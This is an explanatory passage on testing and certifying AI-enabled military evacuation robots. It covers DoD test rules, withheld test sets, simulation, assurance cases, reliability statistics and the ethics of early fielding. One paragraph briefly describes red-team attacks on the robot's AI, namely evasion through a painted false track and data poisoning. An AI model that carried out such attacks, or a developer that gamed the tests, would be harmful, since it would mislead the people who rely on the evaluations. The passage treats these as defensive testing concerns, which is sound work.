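The robot's vision network has learned from pictures how to recognise a track or a ditch, so nobody can read the rules it uses. The guidebook gives the example of a network that seems to recognise stop signs but responds to a certain shade of red. The evacuation robot's network might have learned to recognise a track by the green grass beside it. It would then do well on test pictures taken in the same summer as its training pictures, but badly in winter.

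The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) has rules to expose such shortcuts. It governs operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, as well as live-fire testing of how well they survive attack and how lethal their weapons are. It divides the data into four sets.

| Dataset | Purpose | Do the developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaching the network | Yes |
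| Validation | Checking its progress and tuning its settings | Yes |
| Test | Assessing the finished network | Yes |
| Independent test | Assessing how it will perform in operations | No |

The independent set must not share any examples with the others. It must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include out-of-distribution examples. For this robot, it might contain pictures taken in snow, in smoke or through a muddy lens. The organisations that run the tests keep the set from the developers, who could otherwise train the network on it, deliberately or not.

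Suppose the network gets 97% of the shared test pictures right. On the withheld set, it gets 96% of the familiar pictures right but only 71% of the unfamiliar ones. If one withheld picture in ten is unfamiliar, its overall score is 93.5%, which looks like a small drop. The testers have to report the two groups separately to reveal the weakness on unfamiliar pictures.

The manual does not set a minimum share of unfamiliar examples or a pass mark. Testers have to define what counts as adequate, for instance by measuring how much the test data differ from the training data. A programme short of time could therefore meet the wording of the rule by adding only a few slightly hazy images to its tests.

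A withheld set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If testers show the developers every picture that the network got wrong, the developers can train on them, which will raise the next score even if the network handles new scenes no better. The Department of Defense manual provides for the set to grow over time, which helps if testers also retire the pictures they have revealed.

A good test result for one version of a network does not show that later versions are robust. Training a network again on the same data can produce a different network. Engineers may also compress it to fit the robot's small computer, which can change its outputs. According to the manual, testers should consider both effects. They therefore need to test the version that will run on the robot.

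### Gaps in the manual's coverage

The manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. The manual is due to be updated when test procedures for these technologies mature.

These exclusions cover much of the technology described in earlier sections. Kumar and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach their robot to walk. If the army chose such a robot, the manual would apply to its vision but not to its walking controller. It also would not cover the language model that a robot dog used to question casualties in Texas. The department's general rules on operational testing still apply to these machines, but testers have no equivalent specific procedures to follow.

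The promised update to manual 5000.101 had not appeared by July 2026. *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list kept by the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), includes changes to other manuals from that month but shows no revision to 5000.101 since its original date of 9 December 2024. The Pentagon has also cut the test office that issued the manual. The 2025 guidebook covers more kinds of system, but it only offers advice.

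### Simulation and mixed tests

The robot will face different combinations of weather, ground, light, traffic, radio conditions and enemy action. Twenty such factors with three settings each give about 3.5 billion combinations. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, an autonomous system may face billions to trillions of combinations, far too many to test in field trials.

Simulators can run many of these cases faster than real time. The guidebook recommends starting with large batches of simulated trials on single components, then moving to groups of components and finally the whole robot. The early results show where the robot easily succeeds and where it is bound to fail. Testers can then reserve expensive field trials for the conditions in between.

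The field trials also check the simulator. If it predicts that the robot will cross deep mud in 95% of trips, but the real robot gets through in only six trips out of ten, the simulated mud is probably too firm. The engineers then have to correct the simulated mud and repeat every test that depended on it, including those the robot passed.

Another test runs the software on the robot's own computer in a simulated environment. This can reveal decisions that are correct but late. For example, the software might recognise a crater in 0.05 seconds on a laboratory machine but take 0.4 seconds on the robot's slower computer. At two metres per second, the robot would then travel 80 centimetres before recognising the crater, instead of ten.

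Some dangers are too rare or too harmful to stage for real, so testers mix real and simulated elements. The Pentagon calls this live, virtual and constructive testing. In the live element, the evacuation robot drives across a real field. In the virtual element, a soldier in a simulator drives a second vehicle that exists only in software. In the constructive element, a computer generates enemy drones and adds them to the real robot's sensor data, and the robot has to seek cover from them.

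All these tests are limited because a simulator contains only what its builders thought to include. If they left out the dust that gradually coats a lens, no number of simulated trips will show that the robot can no longer see after an hour.

### Looking for the conditions that break it

Testers who vary one condition at a time can miss failures that occur only when two conditions combine. Combinatorial testing covers these combinations systematically. Suppose a team varies visibility, ground, radio link and load, with three settings for each. Testing every combination would take 81 trips. The nine trips below include every pair of settings from different conditions at least once.

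| Trip | Visibility | Ground | Link | Load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear | Dry track | Steady | Empty |
| 2 | Clear | Mud | Weak | 60 kg |
| 3 | Clear | Rubble | Lost | 100 kg |
| 4 | Haze | Dry track | Weak | 100 kg |
| 5 | Haze | Mud | Lost | Empty |
| 6 | Haze | Rubble | Steady | 60 kg |
| 7 | Dense smoke | Dry track | Lost | 60 kg |
| 8 | Dense smoke | Mud | Steady | 100 kg |
| 9 | Dense smoke | Rubble | Weak | Empty |

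If the robot fails on trip 7, the cause could be the smoke, the lost link or the two together. The team can repeat the trip in smoke with a steady link, and again in clear air with the link lost. If the robot succeeds both times, the combination probably caused the failure.

The nine trips do not cover every set of three conditions, which would take 27 trips. None of them combines smoke, mud and no link, so the tests would miss a failure that needs all three. Each trip also happens only once, so the matrix can reveal weaknesses but can't measure how often they occur. A robot that fails one time in five in some condition could easily pass.

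Testers can also search for the point where the robot's behaviour changes. Suppose it succeeds in a simulator with 20 metres of visibility and fails with five. The software next tries 12.5 metres, halfway between, and keeps halving the gap. After four trials, it has located the point to within a metre. Real searches are harder because several conditions vary together and the robot may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Still, Woods's theory of brittleness needs this kind of step-by-step measurement, and the results show testers where to hold their field trials. A robot that fails half of its trials near that point will not necessarily fail half of its missions, since most missions may take place in much easier conditions.

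In failure-path testing, the team causes faults on purpose. It unplugs the lidar, delays the operator's commands by two seconds or makes the camera keep repeating the same picture. A monitor that checks only whether pictures keep arriving would miss the frozen camera. The team also needs to test combinations of faults. The CERBERUS robot that stayed stuck in Kentucky had lost its link and met a blocked path at the same time.

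Two techniques help to find software faults with fewer resources. In fuzz testing, a program feeds the software random and unexpected inputs until it fails. In differential testing, engineers run similar programs on the same inputs and look for differences in the outputs. For example, they might give the old and new versions of a route planner 10,000 maps and inspect only those on which the routes differ. This comparison will miss any mistake that both versions make.

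An enemy, unlike a random fault, adapts to the robot, so the army asks a red team, a group that plays the enemy, to defeat it. The red team notices that the robot always waits under trees when it loses its link, so it jams the radio and watches the nearest wood. The robot gives away its patient's location even though it followed its rules. The Department of Defense manual also requires live-fire tests to include attacks on the AI. These include evasion, in which an attacker deceives the system, perhaps by painting a false track on the ground, and data poisoning, in which someone tampers with the data used to build or test it. The results depend on how well the red team imitates the enemy, whose tactics may change before the robot reaches the front.

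### From wooden ramps to a muddy field

The robot's first physical trials take place on an obstacle course. NIST, the US standards institute, worked with emergency responders and manufacturers to develop standard test methods for response robots, and ASTM International publishes many of these methods as standards. The obstacles include stairs, hurdles, wooden ramps that tilt the robot from side to side, and stepfields, which are blocks of wooden posts at different heights that imitate rubble. The operator drives the robot without seeing it directly. Testers record how many times it completes the course and how long it takes.

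Plywood test ramps don't closely resemble a battlefield, but they stay the same from one test to the next. If engineers fit wider tracks and the robot then crosses a muddy field more easily, drier weather may be the reason. If the robot does better on the ramps, they can rule out the weather, though the operator may have improved with practice. Buyers can also compare robots that different laboratories tested on apparatus of the same design. Ramp tests can't show how a robot will cope with wet clay, smoke and a weak radio signal at the same time.

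The team then moves to a test field and makes the trips harder in stages. The robot starts in clear weather with a weighted dummy on the stretcher and a person beside it holding a stop button. Later trips add mud, haze and a weak communications link. The hardest take place at night, in smoke, with the link cut and a new obstacle on the way back. The robot moves to the next stage only when it meets a standard the team set beforehand. The dummy carries motion sensors, because a robot that always reaches the ambulance may still jolt its passenger hard enough to restart bleeding.

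If the robot is scarce or expensive, the team can first install its software on a cheaper vehicle. The Department of Defense guidebook describes a similar progression for aircraft, from simulated models to small drones and then to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that machine-learned controllers have flown. Tests on the cheaper vehicle can reveal mistakes in route planning, but if it is lighter, it will not sink into mud as the robot does.

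After each repair, the team has to decide how much to test again. A new route planner could affect almost everything the robot does, so many earlier trials have to be repeated, while a new colour scheme on the operator's map should affect very little. The guidebook recommends code isolation, keeping safety-critical software separate from the rest so that small changes elsewhere need only limited testing. The team still has to identify the critical software correctly, because even a new colour scheme could lead an operator to mistake a ditch for a road and send the robot into it.

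### Trials with the people who will use it

Soldiers and medics operate the robot in the last trials because the engineers who built it know its quirks and can compensate for them without noticing. Before the war, nobody had checked whether operators of the Patriot missile system could cope when it misclassified tracks.

The Department of Defense manual requires testers to examine whether users can predict and interpret what the system does, including when it leaves its expected envelope, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm. According to the department's companion guidebook, *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), testing of trust and teamwork should inform both the design of a system and the plans for its use. Leaving this testing until the end can lead to costly rework.

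Testers do not yet have good measures of robustness. The guidebook on autonomous systems describes the existing ones as immature and warns that reaction time and accuracy may miss much of what matters. Suppose two operators each supervise 20 trips, eight of which contain a planted fault that calls for manual control. One takes over on all eight, but also on six trips where the robot was doing well. The other never takes over needlessly but misses three of the faults. Both may react within two seconds when they take over. Which operator is better depends on how much harm a missed fault causes compared with a needless takeover, and that differs between a clear track and a minefield.

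The trials also have to include people who never trained with the robot. A medic from another unit may load the stretcher, and the patient may not know what the robot will do next. If frightened patients try to climb off whenever it stops, better driving software won't solve the problem.

### Assurance cases and SACE

By now the team has a hazard analysis, test scores, simulation results and trial reports. A commander cannot tell from these documents alone whether the robot is safe enough, so the team brings them together in an assurance case. The case starts with a main claim, such as "the robot is acceptably safe for carrying stable patients up to five kilometres along surveyed tracks". It divides this into smaller claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence, and explains why the evidence is sufficient.

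One of the smaller claims might be that the robot reaches cover within two minutes of losing its link. The evidence includes simulated trips and 40 field trials. The team also lists reasons the claim could be false, which the Department of Defense guidebook calls "defeaters". For instance, all the trials may have taken place in summer, when the trees had leaves. The team can then run winter trials or limit the claim to summer.

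The evidence a robot needs for approval under the guidebook also depends on its safety mechanisms. A robot with a validated run-time monitor can gain approval with weaker evidence about the rest of its software, because the monitor will step in if that software fails. That reasoning doesn't hold for an evacuation robot in an open field, where the monitor may have no safe action to switch to.

For machine-learning components, the guidebook recommends AMLAS, a method from the University of York. In 2022, York's researchers published a companion method for whole systems, Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE). Engineers using SACE first define and justify the operating context. They identify hazardous scenarios within it, decide how the machine should operate to stay safe in them, and turn this into safety requirements and a design. They then address component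 failures and operation outside the defined context, and verify that the system meets its requirements. Each stage adds an argument and evidence to the safety case.

SACE's stage on operation outside the context is especially useful in austere settings. The army has defined the robot's context as surveyed tracks, but shelling may destroy a track while the robot is on it, and an argument that covers only surveyed tracks would then no longer apply. SACE requires the engineers to show how the robot will detect that it is leaving its context and how it will limit the danger. It gives them a structure for this argument, but they still have to find a fallback that works.

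### When the conclusion comes first

The strongest criticism of assurance cases is that people can start from the conclusion that a system is safe and then look for evidence. An army that has already bought 200 robots, for example, wants to read that they are safe, and a skilled writer can find support for that. Leveson, who developed STPA, has warned that asking engineers to argue that a system is safe encourages them to look for supporting evidence and overlook the rest.

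In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious dangers. The people who prepared it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe because the type had flown for decades, and they treated the work largely as paperwork to confirm that belief.

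A biased team can do the same with the robot's 40 lost-link trials. Suppose the robot reached cover in 36 of them, or 90%. If the team blames three of the four failures on faulty test equipment and excludes them, the success rate rises to 36 out of 37, or 97%. Even if each exclusion sounds reasonable, the new rate is biased because the team didn't check the 36 successes for faulty equipment.

The army can make it harder for a team to select only favourable evidence. It can require the team to fix the main claim, the pass marks and the rules for excluding trials before testing begins, and to list every trial in its case, including those it left out. It can also pay an independent group to argue that the robot is unsafe, with access to the raw data and the right to order new tests. A withheld test set also helps, because it prevents developers from choosing the pictures on which their network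 performs best.

The criticism is therefore a good reason to distrust a case that only the robot's supporters wrote and reviewed, but a weaker reason to abandon assurance cases, since a biased team could just as easily write a misleading test report. With a written argument, a critic can at least see which evidence supports which claim, and where there is none. But even an honestly written case with a hostile reviewer can't make up for missing trials. If the robot has lost its link in only 40 trials, the case can't support a stronger claim than those trials allow.

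## How much testing is enough?

The robot in the lost-link tests reached cover in 36 of its 40 trials. With four failures, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 21%, about twice the rate the team observed. Even if it had succeeded in all 40 trials, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

### Counting clean runs

Suppose a robot fails on a fraction p of its trips. It completes one trip with probability 1 − p. If the trips are independent, it completes n of them in a row with probability

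(1 − p)ⁿ

A bad robot is therefore unlikely to produce a long clean run. Testers usually claim 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p if a robot that failed at exactly that rate would do this well no more than 5% of the time. Setting the probability to 0.05 and solving for n gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

If p is 1%, n comes to just over 298, so the team needs 299 clean trips. To claim a failure rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995. At four trips a day, 299 trips take 75 days and 2,995 take just over two years.

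The 95% means that a robot that fails 1% of the time would rarely pass the test. It is not the probability that this robot is good. If an army's suppliers hardly ever build a robot that fails less than 1% of the time, most of the robots that pass may still be bad ones that passed by chance.

After n clean trips, the highest plausible failure rate is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small p, the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. The statistician Hanley explained this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons who might call a technique safe because it has not yet harmed anyone. After ten clean operations, the rule gives 30%, which is slightly more cautious than the exact formula's 26%.

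One failure in 299 trips raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%. To claim a rate below 1%, the team needs 473 trips in total if the robot fails once and 628 if it fails twice. The team also has to choose the number of trips beforehand. If it plans 299 trips and extends the test to 473 only when it sees a failure, a robot that fails on 1% of trips will pass 7.6% of such tests instead of 5%.

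A test this strict can also reject good robots. One that fails once in 1,000 trips, ten times better than the requirement, has a 26% chance of at least one failure in 299 trips. Military planners often settle for less confidence. The STAT T&E COE (2013), an American centre for test statistics, describes a "three times rule" in which testers fly a drone that should average 100 hours between failures for 300 hours and allow one failure. That gives 80% confidence, so a drone that only just misses the requirement passes about one test in five. A drone twice as reliable as required passes only 56% of the time.

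### What the formula assumes

The formula treats each trip as an independent test. Suppose the team makes its 300 trips over 30 days, ten a day. If the state of the ground decides whether the robot gets through, and the ground stays the same all day, then after the first trip each day, the other nine add almost no information. The team has closer to 30 independent trials, which support a claim that the failure rate is below about 10%, not 1%.

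Counting decisions instead of trips makes this mistake worse. A robot that makes ten decisions a second makes 72,000 in a two-hour trip, so a supplier that advertises a million correct decisions is describing about 14 trips.

The formula also requires every trip to test the same system. If engineers repair a fault after trip 200, the next trip is the first for the repaired robot. The repair may well have improved the robot, but it could also have introduced a new fault, so the engineers can't count the earlier trips as tests of the repaired version.

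Most important for austere settings, the test conditions have to occur as often as they will in use. Take a robot that succeeds on 99% of trips in clear air and 60% in dust. If a tenth of the trips are dusty, its overall success rate is

0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 60% = 95.1%

If half are dusty, the success rate falls to 79.5% and the failure rate more than quadruples, even though the robot performs exactly as well in each condition as before. The Patriot batteries faced the same kind of change in 2003, when there were many more friendly aircraft in the sky.

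More trips at the same site would only give a more precise figure for the wrong mix of conditions. In its advice to the Pentagon on evaluating learned models, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2021) recommends test data that reflect the important conditions and their likelihood. It says evaluators should adjust the mix when their expectations of the threat change. Where they don't know the likelihoods, they can report results separately for each condition. A commander who expects dust on half the routes can then calculate a figure of 79.5% without a new test.

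Reporting results separately for each condition requires more trials, though. If the team divides 300 failure-free trips equally among ten conditions, each condition gets 30, and the team can again claim only that the failure rate in each is below about 10%.

### Road safety and flight software

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death (three divided by the 2013 rate). A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

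The cars would have to travel much further to show that they were better, as the table shows.

| What the cars have to demonstrate | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than the human one, with no failures at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| Their own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| A rate 20% below the human one, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

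Driving eleven billion miles would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. If the cars were only 5% safer than human drivers, the required distance would rise to 215 billion miles. These figures are optimistic because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen by more than a third since 1994.

Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has almost covered the 275 million miles, the shortest of the distances for deaths. It counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had on the same streets, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. These are the company's own calculations, but the American insurers' research institute also found 81% fewer injury crashes over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. It also found that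 in Austin the cars crashed 4% more often than human drivers, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, a French news report.

The mileage still doesn't settle the question about deaths. Clubic reports that the company has too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. The Arizona newspaper article *Data* mentions a motorcyclist who ran into the back of a Waymo car in September 2025, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. The national death rate includes deaths regardless of fault, so a fair comparison must include this one. Counting one death raises the distance needed from 275 million to about 435 million miles. The mileage also doesn't show how the cars would perform in snow, since hardly any falls in the cities where they drive.

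Computer scientists had encountered the problem earlier, in aircraft. In the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight software with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour mission. Such software would run for an average of ten billion hours between failures. Observing a single failure would take, on average, more than a million years with one test computer, or 114 years with 10,000.

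Some engineers hoped to avoid the wait by fixing bugs one at a time and extrapolating from the falling failure rate. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an experimental program whose failure rate had dropped from 98% of inputs after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. On that trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last one would take 340,000 years to find. Building several versions of the software and having them vote does not help either, because the calculation then relies on the versions failing independently, and showing that would take just as much testing.

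An evacuation robot does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. An army might accept one stranded patient in 1,000 trips if stretcher parties do worse. Showing that the robot meets this standard with 95% confidence would take 2,995 test trips without a failure, which the army could complete if it had the money and two years. Testing is feasible but slow, so methods that eliminate nine in ten trials could make a real difference.

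### Making rare failures common

Simulation saves time only if the simulated trips are informative. Most are not, because nothing goes wrong. Importance sampling makes dangerous conditions more frequent in the simulator, then corrects for having done so:

P̂ = (1/N) Σ I(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here P̂ is the estimated failure rate and N is the number of simulated trips. For trip i, xᵢ is the set of conditions, and I(xᵢ) is 1 if the robot fails and 0 if it succeeds. p(xᵢ) is the probability of those conditions in real use, and q(xᵢ) is their probability in the simulator. If the simulator makes some conditions 500 times more common than they are in real use, each failure in those conditions counts as 1/500 of a failure.

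Suppose a severe dust storm occurs on one trip in 1,000, and the robot fails in 20% of storms and never otherwise. Its true failure rate is 1 in 5,000. In 10,000 ordinary simulated trips, testers would see about two failures, but could easily see none or five. If they instead simulated 1,000 trips and put a storm into half of them, they would see about 100 failures. Storms would be 500 times as common as in reality, so each failure would count as 1/500 of a failure, giving an estimated rate of (100/500)/1,000, or 1 in 5,000. The typical error of this estimate is under 10%. Ordinary simulation would need about 555,000 trips to be as precise.

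That speed-up depends on knowing which conditions are dangerous. If the robot also fails on one clear-weather trip in 5,000, perhaps because low sun dazzles its camera, the true failure rate doubles. But with only 500 clear trips in the simulator, testers would see no such failure nine times out of ten, and they would report the old figure with the same apparent precision. The other time, a single clear-weather failure, with its weight of almost 2, would raise the estimate roughly elevenfold.

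Adaptive stress testing searches for dangerous conditions, so testers don't need to know them in advance. A learning program controls the disturbances in the simulator, such as gusts, sensor errors and the movements of other vehicles. It earns a reward when the robot fails and loses points for each improbable disturbance, so over many attempts it learns to find likely ways for the robot to fail. For example, it would choose three mishaps that each have a one in ten chance over a single event with a one in a million chance, because the three together happen once in 1,000 trips. In 2015, engineers used the method to look for near-collisions when testing software that warns airliners about one another.

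A search for failures produces a list of failures to fix, but it doesn't measure how often the robot will fail. A robot might have one type of failure that happens once in 1,000 trips, or 50 types that each happen that often, and a search that stops after finding the first can't distinguish the two cases. If the search finds nothing, the robot may be safe, or the search may not have been good enough to find its failures.

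Some road tests combine a learned search with importance sampling. In 2023, a team led by University of Michigan engineers reported in *Nature* that it had made safety tests of driverless cars 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The team trained the simulated drivers around the test car to behave dangerously only at safety-critical moments, then weighted the results to match ordinary traffic. It also tested a real car on a track with simulated traffic around it.

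The weighting worked because the engineers had extensive records of how people drive, from which they could estimate how often a driver cuts in too closely. Nobody has comparable records of how often shells crater a farm track or a jammer switches on. Without them, testers can still use the search to find faults, but they can't turn the results into a trustworthy failure rate. Even with such records, importance sampling only speeds up measurement of the simulated robot, so if the simulated mud is too firm, the estimated failure rate will be wrong for the real one.

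### Using what the team already knows

The formula for clean runs leaves out what the team knew before the first trip from a hazard analysis, component tests and perhaps years of experience with a similar vehicle. Bayesian methods combine this evidence with the trial results, but it is hard to express prior knowledge as numbers that the evidence supports.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) develops a cautious version, conservative Bayesian inference. An assessor states only a limited belief, such as "I am 80% confident that this robot fails less than once in 10,000 trips". Many different sets of prior beliefs fit that statement, and the method uses the least favourable. In a simple case, the confidence C that the failure rate is no higher than p after n clean trips is at least

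C = c(1 − a)ⁿ / [c(1 − a)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − p)ⁿ]

where c is the assessor's initial confidence that the failure rate is no higher than a. The worst case puts all the remaining doubt just above p, where a clean record does least to remove it.

The table gives the number of clean trips needed for 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, when a is 1 in 10,000.

| Initial confidence | Clean trips needed |
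|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 80% | 1,730 |
| 50% | 3,270 |

With strong prior evidence, the team saves more than 2,000 of the 2,995 trips, but with weak evidence it needs more trips than the simple formula requires. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by one of the researchers behind this work, also argues that strong claims remain hard to prove and that confidence after safe operation depends heavily on confidence before it. A supplier therefore has an incentive to exaggerate its initial confidence. Raising that figure from 80% to 90% takes no effort and replaces 900 trips, so an independent assessor should set it before the trials begin.

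Assessors can use the same approach to reuse trials from another place or season. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a driverless car that has operated in winter and will now operate in summer. Difficult situations make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving, so the assessor is 90% confident that the car is no more likely to fail in summer. For each season, the assessor is also 80% confident that the car fails in fewer than one situation in 10,000. The assessor wants to show that it fails in fewer than one in 1,000 in summer.

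After 200 clean summer situations, confidence in this claim is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises it to about 89.9%, the same gain as adding about 120 more summer ones. At that rate, about eight old winter situations replace one new summer situation, and the benefit levels off as more winter situations are added. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues calculated these figures from invented test results, so they illustrate the method, not a saving achieved with a real car.

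The method also works only if the new conditions are no worse than the old ones. An evacuation robot usually moves from a training area to a front with more smoke, more jamming and worse ground, so a unit can infer little from its clean training record about how much worse it will do there. The unit could more safely reuse evidence from harsher conditions, for example by counting trips near the front when it moves the robot to a quieter sector.

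### After an update

Software rarely stays the same for two years. If the army updates its robot every month and makes four trips a day, each version gets about 120 trips. Even if every trip succeeds, the team can't claim a failure rate below about 2.5% for the current version, no matter how many thousands of trips the robot has made in total.

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) takes the strict view that tests support a reliability claim only for the version tested. Engineers can sometimes use a statistical model to carry confidence over from an older version, but this is probably not feasible for learned components, because nobody can explain what has changed inside the network. An engineer who corrects one line of a route planner can list the situations the change affects, whereas retraining a vision network to recognise smoke can change how it classifies snow.

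As a middle course, researchers are working on methods that give an older version's safe operation partial credit, provided that the assessor has grounds to believe the new version is an improvement. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reviews several of these methods. The grounds for that belief have to come from evidence other than the trips themselves. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues kept the car's software fixed and left the case where both software and conditions change to future work. Waymo assesses the readiness of each software release separately and uses accumulated mileage as a check afterwards.

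Old trials are still useful even when they no longer count towards a failure rate. Engineers can turn every past failure into a test that the new version has to pass, and they can replay recorded trips to test it in realistic situations. This catches old faults that return, but not faults the update introduces in situations nobody recorded.

A robot that keeps learning in the field is the extreme case of this problem, because every trip may produce a new version. Robots that start out identical also become different systems, so a clean trip by one is weak evidence about the others. The RMA walking controller avoids this because its networks stay fixed, so the trials also test how it adapts. For a robot whose networks do change, the army could freeze them between approved updates and treat each update as a new version. It could also test the learning process by letting many copies learn from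 different experiences and then testing each copy. But each learning history then counts as a single trial, so the army would need clean results from 299 separately trained robots instead of 299 clean trips.

### Conditions nobody listed

Importance sampling needs a probability for each condition, so it can't cover a condition that nobody has listed. Field trips include whatever conditions happen to be there. They also allow a rough estimate of how likely the next trip is to bring something new, using a method that grew out of Alan Turing's codebreaking in the Second World War. His colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953 and applied it to naturalists' samples to estimate the chance that the next animal belongs to a species not yet seen.

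Suppose testers record the main difficulty on each of 300 trips, and 12 kinds of difficulty occur exactly once. The chance that the next trip brings a kind they have never seen is about 12 in 300, or 4%. A unit that makes 25 more trips should expect about one new kind of difficulty. If every kind had occurred many times, the estimate would be close to zero, and the testers would have some reason to think their list was nearly complete for that place.

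The estimate gives the chance of a surprise but not its consequences, which might range from a short delay to a patient's death. It also misses any condition that testers failed to recognise as new, such as a slow build-up of dust on the lens that they recorded as "haze". And it applies only where they collected the data, so an estimate near zero after three hundred trips in a Polish forest would not tell us the chance of a surprise in the rubble of a Ukrainian town.

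Enemy action is even harder to account for, because testers cannot estimate the frequency of an attack that nobody has invented yet. If a jammer that imitates the operator's commands appears the week after the trials end, the 299 clean trips still accurately record how the robot performed without it, but they do not show how the robot would perform against it.

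## When is it right to field a system whose robustness is unproven?

Soldiers continue to be wounded while an army tests its robot, and some doubt will remain no matter how long the trials last. The army therefore has to ask whether using the robot is better than what would happen without it.

### The case for fielding early

In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Kalra and Groves compared allowing driverless cars onto American roads once they were about 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were far safer. They found that allowing the cars earlier would generally save more lives, because people would keep dying in ordinary crashes during the wait.

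Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, has applied similar reasoning to weapons. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025, according to Military Times. Acquisition risk is roughly the chance of buying something that doesn't work, and operational risk is the danger to troops who go without it. But the two are hard to separate, because any fault in a hastily bought evacuation robot becomes an operational risk once a patient is aboard.

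Supporters of early fielding also point out that use reveals faults that tests miss.

The comparison with cars is imperfect, though, because Kalra and Groves assumed cars that were already safer than human drivers, and nobody knows whether a robot of unproven robustness is safer than a human.

### A comparison of expected deaths

The figures in this example are invented. A robot loses the patient in 20% of evacuations. A three-person crew loses the patient in only 15%, but each member of the crew has a 10% chance of being killed on the trip. The expected deaths per evacuation are

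robot: 0.20

crew: 0.15 + 3 × 0.10 = 0.45

The robot is the better choice by this measure, although the patient would be safer with the crew. If the risk to each crew member is 1%, the crew's figure falls to 0.18 and the crew becomes the better choice. The two options are equal when the risk is about 1.7%.

The same calculation shows that an unproven robot is easiest to justify where people face the greatest danger, because the army needs less evidence there. If the 20% comes from eight failures in 40 trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 33%. On the dangerous route, that would not change the decision, because the robot would have to lose 45% of its patients to do as badly as the crew. On the safer route, the robot is the better choice only if its true rate is below 18%, and it would take thousands of trials to tell 18% from 20%.

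The sum omits some risks, such as those of recovering the robot after a failed trip. If two soldiers go out each time, each with a 10% risk of death, that adds 0.04 deaths per evacuation. The comparison also changes if commanders would not send a crew at all. The alternative is then to leave the patient where he is, and if 60% of patients would die waiting, even a poor robot is an improvement.

The prospect of a better robot next year is a weak reason not to field the present one. In 100 evacuations on the dangerous route, 45 people would die if crews were used and 20 if the present robot were used, and the army could still replace that robot when the better one arrived. Waiting saves lives only if fielding the present robot hinders the adoption of the later one, for instance by using up its budget or by killing so many patients that units refuse to use any robot again.

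### What the sum leaves out

Robots that run the same software can all fail on the same day, whereas human crews rarely make the same mistake at once. An average of 20 losses in 100 evacuations could mean scattered breakdowns over several months, or months without trouble followed by a morning when a new jammer strands every robot on the road. The expected deaths are the same, but in the second case a clean record gives no warning, and an enemy who finds the flaw can choose when to use it. Gallego (2026), a US senator, describes a similar danger in a letter about autonomous weapons. An accident could lead other countries to restrict American access to bases and airspace, which gives adversaries a reason to provoke one by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

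The robot also moves risk from the crew to the patient, whose chance of dying rises from 15% to 20%. Many soldiers might accept that to keep three comrades out of danger, but they can't weigh a risk that nobody has measured, and an unconscious patient can't give an answer. A unit could ask its soldiers before a mission, provided it told them how uncertain the risk was. Villagers who use the same farm track as the robot don't get that choice, and they gain nothing from the trip.

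Early failures can also create distrust that lasts after the fault is fixed. The restrictions on Patriot after the 2003 shootdowns are one example. A robot that loses its first three patients may go unused long after engineers have repaired it. Any estimate of the lives saved by early fielding should subtract the lives lost to this distrust.

### Stretchers and weapons

The calculation suits an unarmed stretcher robot because the person most at risk is already in danger. A weapon can kill people who would otherwise have been safe, such as the crew of the Tornado that the Patriot battery shot down. An air-defence battery also exposes many more people, since it endangers every friendly aircraft within range, while a stretcher robot endangers its patient and whoever is near its route.

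Stretcher robots and weapons also differ in their fallbacks. A stretcher robot in an open field may have no safe option, so taking a risk is not in itself a fault. A weapon can usually hold fire when its target is uncertain, which justifies a stricter standard for weapons. Incoming missiles are a difficult exception, because holding fire can kill the people the weapon protects.

### Directive 3000.09

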